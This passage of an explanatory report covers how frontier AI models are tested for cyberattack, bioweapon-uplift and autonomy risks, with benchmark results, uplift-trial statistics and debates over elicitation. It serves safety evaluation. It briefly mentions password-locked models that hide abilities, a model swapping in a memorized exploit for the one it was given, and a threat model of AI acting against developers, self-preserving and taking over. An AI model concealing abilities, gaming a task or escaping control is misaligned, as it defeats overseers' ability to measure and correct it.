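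The cyber training raised scores on the professional challenges only slightly, within the margin of error, and every version of gpt-oss scored below o3. The researchers also tried having the model imitate a stronger model's successful solutions and having it choose among several possible next steps, but neither method added more than four percentage points. Most failures had little to do with security. The model misjudged time limits, mishandled its tools and gave up too early on promising approaches.

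The researchers concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a little to the biological capabilities already available but would not advance the frontier much. OpenAI says the results "contributed to" its decision to release it.

The researchers acknowledged that their training data was fairly small and included no real zero-day exploits, and that their agent software was basic. They also warned that open-weight models could reach the High level through a series of small steps, which a fixed baseline is meant to prevent.

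The study was careful, but its findings apply to the models of mid-2025. General weaknesses, such as poor time management, held gpt-oss back in cybersecurity, and newer models are much better at long tasks. So a developer could not use the result to argue that cyber training would add little to a model released in late 2026.

### Open-weight models released in 2026

Open-weight models have become much stronger since then. Amazon released Ergo on 1 December 2026. Amazon (2026) reports that it solved 65.4% of the company's own set of software tasks, compared with 55.3% for OpenAI's closed model GPT-5.5. On a public coding test, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored higher than both Ergo and GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had rated Critical for cyberattack. These scores are a reason to test how well open-weight models can attack computers, though they don't measure that ability themselves.

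It is unclear whether Ergo, the 2026 Kimi models or Mistral Large 4, from the French company Mistral, went through anything like malicious fine-tuning before release. Amazon, however, says in its entry for the *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* that it uses "maximal capability assessments" to compare its Nova models with thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Krishna, Memelli and colleagues (2026) published one such evaluation, *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon’s Frontier Model Safety Framework*.

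Outside researchers have not filled the gap. Ubicloud, a cloud company, wrote in 2026 that dedicated independent safety studies of open-weight models "barely exist". Its own study compared how safely Kimi K2.6, two other open-weight models and Claude Opus 4.8 behaved under attack, not how dangerous an attacker could make them.

### When testers stop

No test can cover every prompt, tool and training method, so testers need some rule for stopping. METR's guidelines offer one based on the reasons for failure. Testers improve the model and its software on a set of practice tasks, then measure it on separate tasks. Along the way they sort failures into three kinds:

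- **Spurious failures** have an easy fix that would work almost anywhere. The software may have cut off the instructions, for example, or the model may have refused. Testers fix these even during the final test, or count the attempt as a success.
- **Real failures** have no obvious fix, as when a model misunderstands a difficult technical concept. Testers try to correct them on the practice tasks but let them stand in the final test.
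- **Trade-offs** have a fix that helps on some tasks and hurts on others. A model may check every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens. Testers can treat these as spurious, or correct the main ones in practice and accept the rest.

Testers may stop practising once they have dealt with all the spurious failures and all other major types of failure. If new types keep appearing, they may stop after dealing with the five most important. They then read every final attempt that fell short and state that they know of no easy way to improve the results dramatically. Ideally, another team later tries to prove them wrong.

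The method depends on testers judging correctly which failures are spurious. If they excuse a real failure, they will overestimate the model. METR's *autonomy evals guide* acknowledges this risk. In 2024, METR described its recommendations as "reasoned guesses" and had not yet used them in a full evaluation.

Testers can set token budgets more mechanically, by stopping when extra tokens no longer help. McFadyen and colleagues treat progress as nearly flat if a tenfold increase in tokens would add less than one percentage point. None of the ten models they tested on AISI's capture-the-flag tasks had reached that point at 50 million tokens, so even those scores understate what the models could do. AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets", large enough that a model stops solving harder tasks before its tokens run out.

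Irregular has proposed looking at cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. Suppose ten attempts at $2 each produce one success, for $20 per success. Ten attempts at $10 each produce eight successes, for $12.50 per success, and ten attempts at $40 each all succeed, for $40 per success. The $10 budget has the lowest cost per success, so it suits an attacker who wants to save money. But a government's hackers might be willing to pay $40, so testing at the $10 budget may fall well short of the worst case.

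Testers can also check whether their methods work. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calls for a positive control, which means trying the same methods on a reference model known to have the ability. METR similarly suggests testing with a "password-locked" model, which hides an ability unless the prompt contains a password. If testers cannot bring out an ability they know is there, their failure to find it in a new model is weak evidence that the model lacks it.

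### Can a test be too strong?

Some critics think worst-case tests give models too much help. Bowley argued this in *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?* after Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a corporate network. He calculated that a human expert would do the same job more cheaply, faster and more reliably. On this view, the result is a technical achievement with little bearing on what criminals will do next.

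The same objection applies to other common methods, because a real attacker may have no one to confirm that an answer is right, no way to retry unnoticed and no million dollars for training. METR (2024) designed its example protocol partly to avoid being "overly conservative". Overstating danger can also do harm, since a developer may hold back a useful model and governments may stop taking the warnings seriously.

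Bowley's comparison matters for attackers who can hire the expert, but many can't. Unlike the expert, a model can also work on many targets at once. AISI expects abilities that are prohibitively expensive today to become accessible as tokens get cheaper. This matters most for open-weight models, because their developers have to judge before release what attackers will be able to afford years later.

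Critics tend to overlook that testers may have only weeks with a model, while its users can keep experimenting for as long as it is available. Generous budgets and helpful-only versions partly make up for the shorter time.

How strong a test should be depends on what the tester wants to conclude. A low score is reassuring only if the testers tried at least as hard as a real attacker would, so a developer that wants to rule out a danger should err on the side of giving too much help. A high score obtained with a huge budget and expert hints shows that the ability exists, but not who could use it. To find that out, testers have to vary the help they give and report the results at each level, as McFadyen and colleagues recommend for computing budgets. The results then show what different attackers could do, from people with few resources at low budgets to states at high ones.

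Company frameworks are often vague about how testers will elicit a model's full abilities. Stelling and colleagues gave one company 75% for promising to match elicitation to the resources of the attackers in its threat models. The company lost marks because it did not say what resources it assumed those attackers had.

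## How is cyberattack capability measured?

Testers measure how well a model can attack computers in three main ways. They give it capture-the-flag tasks, which mostly test one skill at a time. They put it in a cyber range, a simulated network where it has to carry out a multi-step attack. They also ask it to find unknown flaws in real software. Most of these tests have no defender trying to stop the model, which is a serious gap because OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyberattack concerns well-defended targets.

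### Capture-the-flag tasks

In a capture-the-flag task, a model has to retrieve a hidden string, which a program can check without human judgement. AISI grades its tasks by the experience a person would need to solve them. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which AISI published in July 2026, used 70 tasks: 18 for people with a technical background but little knowledge of security, 25 for people with one to three years' experience in the field, 19 for people with three to ten years, and 8 for experts with more than ten.

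No model could complete an expert task before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at expert tasks 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

Capture-the-flag tasks test skills in isolation, while a real attack may need dozens of steps across several computers. The tasks are also becoming too easy for models. OpenAI dropped its capture-the-flag set when it tested GPT-6 Astra because scores had come too close to the maximum to be useful.

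Some newer benchmarks use real flaws that the software's makers have since fixed. ExploitBench, from researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd, tests models on 41 flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model gets the flawed version and the fix, and has to write an exploit. It earns credit for up to 16 abilities along the way. The highest is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any code on the target.

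In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) reported for Anthropic that Mythos Preview reached that level on 21 of the 41 flaws. No other model reached it on any of them with the same agent software. On ExploitGym, a set of 898 flaws from a wider range of programs, Mythos Preview built a working exploit for the intended flaw in 157 cases, compared with 15 for Claude Opus 4.6. The testers had turned off some of the usual security protections, so the result overstates how many of those exploits would work on an ordinary computer.

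A model may also have memorized published flaws from its training data. In one ExploitBench task, GPT-6 Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, recalled a different one and used that instead. Astra scored 100% on the benchmark, and OpenAI thinks such memorization may have inflated the score. The company therefore built a second set from 20 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and it discovered and used two flaws that nobody had reported, which it could not have memorized.

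### Cyber ranges

AISI's best-known range, "The Last Ones", simulates a corporate network of about 20 computers in four sections. The attack takes 32 steps, from first looking around to controlling the whole network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network, so the range does not test whether it could break in from outside. A second range, "Cooling Tower", simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system.

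In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete "The Last Ones", succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, each with a budget of 100 million tokens. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. Most of that difference came from the three full completions, which account for 96 of its roughly 220 steps. The seven failed attempts averaged about 18 steps, only slightly more than Opus 4.6's average.

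It failed to complete the "Cooling Tower" range. It got stuck in the part made up of ordinary office systems, so the failure is weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

AISI then received a newer checkpoint, a version of the same model saved later in its development. In May 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that this checkpoint completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10.

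| Model | When AISI reported it | Full completions of "The Last Ones" | Average steps, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | 0 of 10 | 16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | April 2026 | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | May 2026 | 6 of 10 | Not given |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 | Not given |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 1 of 10 | 17 |

Ten attempts is a small sample. Even if the two checkpoints of Mythos Preview were equally good at "The Last Ones", a gap at least as large as the one between 3 and 6 would appear by chance more than a third of the time. The "Cooling Tower" result is harder to attribute to chance, because no model had completed that range before. A developer that tests one checkpoint and releases a later one may therefore release a more capable model than it tested.

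The ability to complete the cyber range "The Last Ones" spread quickly. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, completed it once when UK AISI / CAISI (2026) tested the model, about three months after AISI reported the first completion by any model. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack, and Moonshot AI planned to publish its weights within days. By then, four publicly available closed models had also completed the range, the best of them in 7 of 10 attempts. AISI estimated that other leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed models in cyber ability, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025.

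### How fast the ability is growing

AISI tracks progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long human experts need for tasks that the model completes with an 80% success rate. AISI timed experts on over a third of its narrow tasks and used experts' guesses for the rest. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 16 minutes. AISI then fits an exponential curve to the time horizons of the best models over time to estimate how long the time horizon takes to double.

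In November 2025, the estimated doubling time for AI models' cyber time horizons was eight months. By February 2026, the estimate was 4.7 months, counting from late 2024. A time horizon of 16 minutes would grow in a year to about 45 minutes at the first rate and about 94 minutes at the second.

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend predicted. AISI could not tell whether this was a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend, partly because its tasks were too short. Only six took an expert eight hours or more, and the longest took twelve. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 did the same on five, so the tasks could not show how far ahead of the trend the models were. AISI also allowed only 2.5 million tokens per task, because with no cap the models succeeded so often that it could not calculate a time horizon.

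The earlier estimate of 4.7 months is more robust, since leaving out any one model changes it only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI gets 4.2 months from METR's data on software tasks. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, worked with ten security professionals and estimated a doubling time of 5.7 months for the period since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Lyptus used a 50% success rate, so its time horizons are not directly comparable with AISI's, but its doubling time is similar. All these estimates are based on tasks without defenders, and success against defended systems may grow at a different rate.

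### Searches for unknown flaws

Anthropic found that most of its benchmarks had become too easy for Mythos Preview, so it tested whether the model could find previously unknown flaws in real software, which it could not have memorised. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) describes a simple procedure. Testers put a program and its source code in an environment with no internet access and ask the model to find a security flaw. Many copies of the model work in parallel on different files, starting with those the model rates most likely to contain flaws. Another copy then checks whether each reported flaw is real and important. Human contractors check the most serious reports before Anthropic sends them to the software's maintainers.

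Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. A few had existed for decades. The model could also turn flaws into working exploits, and Anthropic engineers with no formal security training used it to do so overnight. In a comparison using flaws in Firefox, Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits, while Opus 4.6 had produced two in several hundred attempts.

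The number of serious flaws is partly an extrapolation. The contractors had reviewed 198 reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of them. Anthropic sent them the most serious reports first, so that sample may not represent the rest. Outsiders could check very little at the time because over 99% of the flaws were unpatched, and publishing the details would have helped attackers. Anthropic published cryptographic hashes, a kind of digital fingerprint, for some of its findings so that anyone can confirm that the details match the hashes when it later releases them.

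Searches of this kind also can't be scored as a percentage, because nobody knows how many flaws a program contains. The number found depends on the budget as well as the model's ability. One search of the operating system OpenBSD took a thousand runs and cost just under $20,000. A fair comparison of two models would give them the same budget and the same programs to search.

### Project Glasswing

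Anthropic did not release Mythos Preview to the public when it announced the model on 7 April 2026. It gave access to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company committed up to $100 million in usage credits to the project.

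The limited release was meant to let defenders find and fix flaws before models with similar abilities became widely available. Anthropic also lacked safeguards it trusted to block the model's most dangerous outputs, and it wanted to refine them on a less dangerous model first. Cheng and colleagues wrote that the model's skill at building exploits was one of the main reasons for the limited release. They were most worried that it could combine several partial exploits into a complete attack.

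In May they expected such abilities to become widely available within 6 to 12 months. Kimi K3's results partly support that forecast. By July it could occasionally complete AISI's simulated network attack, but it achieved arbitrary code execution on none of ExploitBench's 41 flaws, while the strongest models averaged 20. The strongest models therefore kept their lead longer in exploit development, the ability that worried Anthropic most. In October 2026 the company moved Glasswing members into a larger programme, which gives qualifying security professionals one of three levels of access to its most capable models.

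### Were the results overhyped?

Some critics called the restrictions overblown or a publicity move, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. Others pointed out that GPT-5.5 scored about as well on a range of tests and its release had not led to a catastrophe. The similar scores are a better argument than the lack of a catastrophe, which is weak evidence because the public versions of such models have safeguards and attackers need time to learn what a new tool can do.

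Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?*, a June 2026 review of the public evidence, treats finding flaws and exploiting them as separate abilities. To measure exploitation, Epoch AI combined about 15 benchmarks into one index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). The intervals overlap, so the size of Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5 is uncertain.

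Epoch AI also found that people disagreed partly because some early comparisons used the first checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5 in capability, while Glasswing partners had the stronger one. AISI's results fit this explanation, since the first checkpoint and GPT-5.5 each completed "The Last Ones" three times in ten. Scores on several of the benchmarks were also too close to the maximum to show a difference.

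The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. Across 21 large organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Glasswing had also sharply increased spending on the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. AISLE, a security startup, said that some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, although recognising a flaw may be easier than finding it in a large program.

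Curl, a widely used library for transferring data, was a harder test because its maintainers had already searched the code with other AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better than the earlier tools. This is evidence against a large jump in capability, though curl is among the most heavily audited programs and may have had few flaws left to find.

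XBOW, which sells automated security testing, was more impressed by Mythos Preview, which missed 42% fewer flaws than Opus 4.6 in its tests. XBOW also found that giving GPT-5.5 more time often produced equal or better results for less money. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview's advantage in finding flaws probably lies in raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws are serious. That still matters because people have to check what the model reports.

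Anthropic's claim of a leap is therefore well supported for building exploits but less so for finding flaws. Neither kind of evidence establishes whether the model could attack an organisation that was defending itself.

### Tests with defenders

AISI's ranges had no active defenders, and models were not penalized for setting off alarms. The ranges were also deliberately built with a route to the goal, which a real network may not have. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks to which it already had access. AISI planned to build ranges with monitoring and real-time responses to attacks, but had listed no results from them on its blog by 25 November 2026.

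*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) tested AI attackers on networks with and without AI defenders. The attackers succeeded 41–100% of the time on undefended networks, but only 0–55% when AI agents defended them. In one simulation of a military network, a defender based on Opus 4.6 kept the attacker out of all 15 computers. In a simulated company, it cut the number of computers lost by 45%. Defence evidently makes a large difference, but an attacker that still succeeds up to about half the time is a serious threat. The study predates the stronger attackers of autumn 2026.

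*AgentCyberRange* (2026), from the Nuwa Frontier AI Safety Lab, reports similar findings. Models exploited real flaws in websites, moved through internal networks and altered their attack code to get past defences on individual computers. But their results varied a lot between runs, they struggled with long attacks after the initial break-in, and they left signs that a defender could notice.

The models of autumn 2026 are stronger. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 met or exceeded the cyber performance of Mythos 5, which was modestly better than Mythos Preview. OpenAI based GPT-6 Astra's Critical rating on tests against a browser and an operating system. Its experts supervised the tests for safety but could not offer ideas or steer the work. Astra compromised the browser after 29 hours, but the experts then discovered that this version lacked some of the protections in the public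 release. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the public version. It compromised the operating system in less than 12 hours.

The security firm Irregular tested Astra on 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, with no planted flaws. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 86, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It solved 39% of the challenges labelled "Hard" but only 30% of those labelled "Medium", so these predicted difficulty labels are a rough guide to how hard a challenge is for a model. It solved none of the seven "Elite" challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

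Irregular's finding seems to conflict with OpenAI's, but the tests differed. OpenAI let Astra use the web and up to 64 helper agents, while Irregular tested it on other targets and without public internet access. OpenAI's result is enough to show that Astra has the ability, though Irregular's shows that it is not yet dependable.

Astra improved least at avoiding detection. It succeeded in 52% of Irregular's tests of that skill, compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but scored 100% on attacking simulated networks and on exploiting flaws. The evidence suggests that the best models can break some well-protected software on their own, given enough time and computing power. None of these tests shows that a model can take over a large, well-defended network undetected.

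## How is help with biological and chemical weapons measured?

Testers use proxies to measure how much a model could help with biological and chemical weapons, because they can't have volunteers make a real weapon. They give the model written questions about laboratory work, have specialists probe it, ask people to plan an attack on paper, or watch novices attempt harmless laboratory procedures with and without its help. Each proxy leaves out a large part of the real task. Developers also keep some pass marks and results secret to avoid helping attackers.

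Most published evidence concerns biology. OpenAI concentrates on biological tests and also uses them to rate models for chemical weapons, because biological threats could be more severe, according to its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025). Anthropic ran no chemical tests of its own on Claude Opus 4 in 2025 and relied on analysis by the UK and US government institutes.

### Knowledge and troubleshooting tests

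SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test covers practical problems in virology experiments. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), 172 of the test's 279 questions require images. In the hardest format, each question lists 4 to 10 statements, and an answer is correct only if it selects all the true statements and no false ones. Someone guessing at random on four statements would be right one time in 16. Experts averaged 22.1%, although they answered questions in their own specialities and could use any resource except language models and colleagues.

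Models passed that mark by early 2025. Claude Mythos Preview scored 57.4% in 2026, according to *RSP Evaluations*, a set of notes on Anthropic's tests of the model. But scores from different versions of such tests aren't comparable. The human average was 40% on a set of 350 SecureBio virology questions that OpenAI used in 2025.

Anthropic distinguishes "rule-out" tests, in which a low score shows that a model lacks a dangerous ability, from "rule-in" tests, which are meant to show that a model has it. Question sets can only serve as rule-out tests, because answering questions about an experiment is much easier than carrying it out. Anthropic considers the virology test saturated, since all its recent models beat the experts and the test can no longer rule anything out. Epoch AI called the same test an exception among largely saturated benchmarks, because models were still far from a perfect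 score. Both descriptions are fair, because the test can still rank models even though it can't rule out a dangerous ability.

### Expert red teams

In expert red-teaming, specialists question a model at length and judge how much it would help an attacker. For Claude Opus 4, biosecurity staff from the consulting firm Deloitte spent three days with both the standard model and a helpful-only version. They then wrote a report, with no pass mark, on whether releasing the model without stronger safeguards would meaningfully increase the risk. They found substantially more risk in some parts of the path to a weapon, but the model also made critical errors that would have stopped many attackers.

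Experts can discover abilities that nobody thought to write a question about. But their conclusions depend on the judgement of a few people, and an expert may spot a wrong answer that would have misled a novice. Testers need an uplift trial to find out what a novice could do.

### Uplift as a ratio and as a difference

In a randomised uplift trial, researchers assign people by chance to a treatment group, which can use the model, or a control group, which usually has only the internet. If *p*ₜ is the treatment group's success rate and *p*꜀ is the control group's, uplift can be expressed in two ways:

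ratio = *p*ₜ / *p*꜀

difference = *p*ₜ − *p*꜀

Relative and absolute increases in success rate can give very different impressions. A rise from 0.1% to 0.5% is a fivefold uplift but adds only 4 successes per 1,000 people, while a rise from 50% to 90% is a 1.8-fold uplift but adds 400.

Take an invented trial with 100 people in each group, in which 10 of the control group and 20 of the treatment group succeed. The ratio is 2 and the difference is 10 percentage points. To see how much of that could be luck, researchers calculate the standard error of the difference:

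√(0.1 × 0.9 / 100 + 0.2 × 0.8 / 100) = 0.05

The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the result, so it runs from 0.2 to 19.8 points. If researchers repeated the trial many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true difference. The result is therefore compatible with anything from almost no uplift to a gain of nearly 20 points.

A small trial can miss even a large effect. Suppose each group has 10 people and the model raises the chance of success from 10% to 40%. If nobody in the control group succeeds, at least five people in the treatment group must succeed for a standard test (Fisher's exact test, two-sided, at the 5% level) to call the result significant. That happens 37% of the time. If one person in the control group succeeds, the treatment group needs at least seven successes, which happens 5% of the time. Across all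 possible outcomes, the trial detects the effect only about 15% of the time, so a finding of "no significant difference" is very weak evidence that the model doesn't help.

### Claude Opus 4 and the ASL-3 safeguards

In Anthropic's small trial for Claude Opus 4, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other groups also had Claude without its safeguards. Deloitte graded the plans.

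The control group averaged 25%, the group using the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 42%, and the group using Opus 4 averaged 63%, which is 2.53 times the control group's average. These scores measure the quality of a plan, not the chance that it would work. All the participants made critical errors.

Anthropic had decided beforehand that a ratio of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable and that a ratio of 5 or more would add significant risk. Opus 4's ratio was below 2.8, but not by enough to reassure the company. If the control group had averaged 22% instead of 25%, the ratio would have been about 2.9, and Anthropic put the uncertainty on each group's average at 13 points either way. The trial could help rule out the danger, but it couldn't have produced a ratio of 5, because with a control average of 25% even perfect plans would have given a ratio of only 4.

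Other results were mixed. Opus 4 beat experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, well short of Anthropic's threshold of 27. But working as an agent on two long virology tasks, with five attempts at each, it scored 83% and 72%. Anthropic counted any score above 80% as evidence that a model had reached the danger level.

In May 2025 Anthropic released Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards because it could not rule out that the model had crossed the threshold for them. It said it might remove them if further tests showed the model did not need them. Sonnet 4 stayed under the lower standard. The filters block only a narrow class of information about weapons, and are meant to stop extended help with making a weapon rather than to hide single facts that anyone can look up. To protect the model's weights, Anthropic introduced more than 100 security controls, including limits on how fast data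 can leave its systems and a requirement that two people authorise access.

### ChatGPT Agent and later models

OpenAI made a similar decision on 17 July 2025, when it released ChatGPT Agent, a system that can browse the web and run code. OpenAI treated the system as High in biology and chemistry, although the company lacked "definitive evidence" that it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm.

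ChatGPT Agent's scores on the question sets differed little from those of earlier models. It did no better than its predecessors on virology troubleshooting. On 108 open-ended questions about faulty laboratory protocols, it scored higher than any other model tested but below 42%, the median score of 19 scientists with PhDs.

The agent improved more at gathering scattered information. It answered four of ten very hard questions, chosen by SecureBio, that depended on searching the scientific literature, while o3 had averaged 1.5. Seven outside experts, who each spent three to five hours with a helpful-only version of it, found that it could do days of research in minutes. They also found errors that could set a semi-experienced person back by months.

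OpenAI based its decision on accumulated small gains, since its earlier models had already been close to the High level. It relied on question sets and expert opinion, not on a trial with novices. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) listed such a trial for only one of seven leading developers, Anthropic.

OpenAI has since taken this precaution routinely. It treated GPT-5's reasoning model as High in biology and chemistry, and did the same for the GPT-5.6 models released in August 2026 and GPT-6 Astra, released that September.

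Anthropic ran another virology planning trial when it tested Mythos Preview. People using the model made an average of 4.3 critical errors, compared with 6.6 for those using Claude Opus 4.6. Stronger models therefore seem to leave fewer mistakes that might stop an attacker, but the plans still contained several.

### Novices answering questions

Two larger studies from February 2026 tested whether models help novices, one through tasks on a computer and the other through work in a laboratory. Their results look contradictory at first.

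In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of biology tasks. Some participants alternated between working with and without language models, and the rest worked only with them or only without them. Those with access could use several leading models from mid-2025, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Access to the models raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, or by a factor of about 3.4. The study's headline figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio. Odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so an odds ratio above 1 is always larger than the corresponding ratio of success rates. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio was 2.63 to 6.87, so chance is unlikely to explain the gain.

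On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices with AI models scored 27.7%, compared with 5.1% for novices without them and 22.2% for experts. This may overstate how well the novices did relative to the experts, because the novices had ample time and the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The models alone often did better than the novices who used them, which suggests that the novices did not use them as effectively as they could have.

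On one long virology task, participants with models scored 53% and those without scored 58%. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the models gave no advantage because everyone had received the key scientific paper. If so, the models' main use on that task would have been to find the right source.

### Novices in the laboratory

The laboratory trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* found much less benefit. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran it for the research organisation Active Site with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. From June to August 2025, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five tasks modelled on the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. They worked alone, with safe stand-ins for dangerous material and no instructions for the tasks.

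The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety filters off. The other 76 had only the internet, with AI tools blocked. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each sample came from.

Four people with access to AI models (5.2% of that group) and five without (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is compatible with anything from models cutting the success rate by about three quarters to models more than doubling it.

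Even with 153 people, the trial was too small to reliably detect an effect on such a hard sequence of tasks. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the control group's actual success rate, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Participants with models did better on some other measures. In growing cells, 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without models, though this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Participants with models also had higher completion rates at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated a 1.4-fold uplift on a typical task, with a 95% credible interval (the range with a 95% probability of containing the true value, under the statistical model) from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after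 seeing the results, so it is weaker evidence than the planned comparison.

The findings of the trial and the on-screen study can both be correct, because a model may help someone answer a question without helping them complete weeks of laboratory work, where one bad step can ruin the rest. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

The trial was not a worst-case test, as its researchers acknowledge. Participants had only four hours of training in using models, and 40% of those with access never uploaded an image to one. The models tested are also out of date. According to METR (2026), the trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. Developers now release new models much faster than researchers can repeat a study like this.

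### Is information the hard part?

Some critics argue that the main obstacles to making a biological weapon have always been a lack of materials and tacit knowledge, such as knowing from the look of a culture that something has gone wrong, rather than a lack of information. If they are right, a model that explains a procedure perfectly would add little danger. The low completion rates in Active Site's trial seem to support their argument.

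SecureBio's researchers replied in two articles. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that "tacit knowledge" covers skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that people can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, while learning to diagnose unfamiliar failures takes years. They contend that the simplest route to misuse needs only the basic skills. Outsiders can't easily check that claim, because the details would be dangerous to publish.

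The laboratory evidence supports part of this reply. More than half of the participants without models managed to grow cells, a task the researchers had expected to be hard because scientists usually learn it from a mentor. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reports that all eight participants in an earlier pilot by the company did surprisingly well on basic laboratory tasks, with or without Claude. But few people in Active Site's trial went beyond single techniques to complete a whole sequence.

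The other reply is that many participants failed because the models gave them bad advice. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reanalysed the results of one of Active Site's tasks with colleagues at SecureBio and RAND. Before starting any laboratory work, participants had to choose the right materials and method, which they could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 participants with access to models as having requested the right materials. Only 12 of them (21%) finished the task, so a lack of hands-on skill looked like the main obstacle.

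Laboratory notebooks showed that many participants had requested several materials and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used a combination of materials and a method that could have worked, and 12 of those (41%) succeeded. Rodriguez and colleagues also found that models from 2026 no longer made several of the mistakes behind these failures and handled poorly written questions better.

The 41% figure may overstate how easy the practical work is, because the people who chose correctly may also have been more careful in the laboratory. The reanalysis still weakens the case for treating the 2025 result as a lasting limit, because better models can fix bad advice, and the models of late 2026 are much better than those in the trial.

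The need for tacit skill is also less of a barrier for trained people. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026). Trials with novices can't measure how much a model would help trained users. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* raises the possibility that automation could eventually reduce the need for manual skill.

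Active Site's trial didn't test how hard it is to obtain materials, because it gave participants an equipped laboratory and supplies. Anthropic argues that cheaper synthetic DNA and standard laboratory kits have made this easier, but an attacker would still have to get them without attracting attention. Forecasters also expect the risk to grow more slowly than laboratory skill. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, they associated a fivefold uplift in a repeat of the trial with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

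## How are autonomy and AI research ability measured?

Testers measure autonomy mainly by the length of the tasks a model can finish without help. They measure AI research ability by how well a model designs experiments and how much of a developer's own research it can do or speed up.

Autonomy and AI research ability can be dangerous without a malicious user, unlike help with biological weapons. The threat model for autonomy, which was also behind ARC Evals' test of GPT-4, is that a model acts against its developers' intentions and keeps itself running. That takes a long series of steps, so a model that loses track after ten minutes would fail. The threat model for AI research is a feedback loop in which a model speeds up the work of building better models, which can then speed it up further. Dangerous abilities may then arrive before anyone has built safeguards against them. When METR evaluated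 OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it treated the automation of AI research as a precursor to a takeover by AI.

### The time horizon

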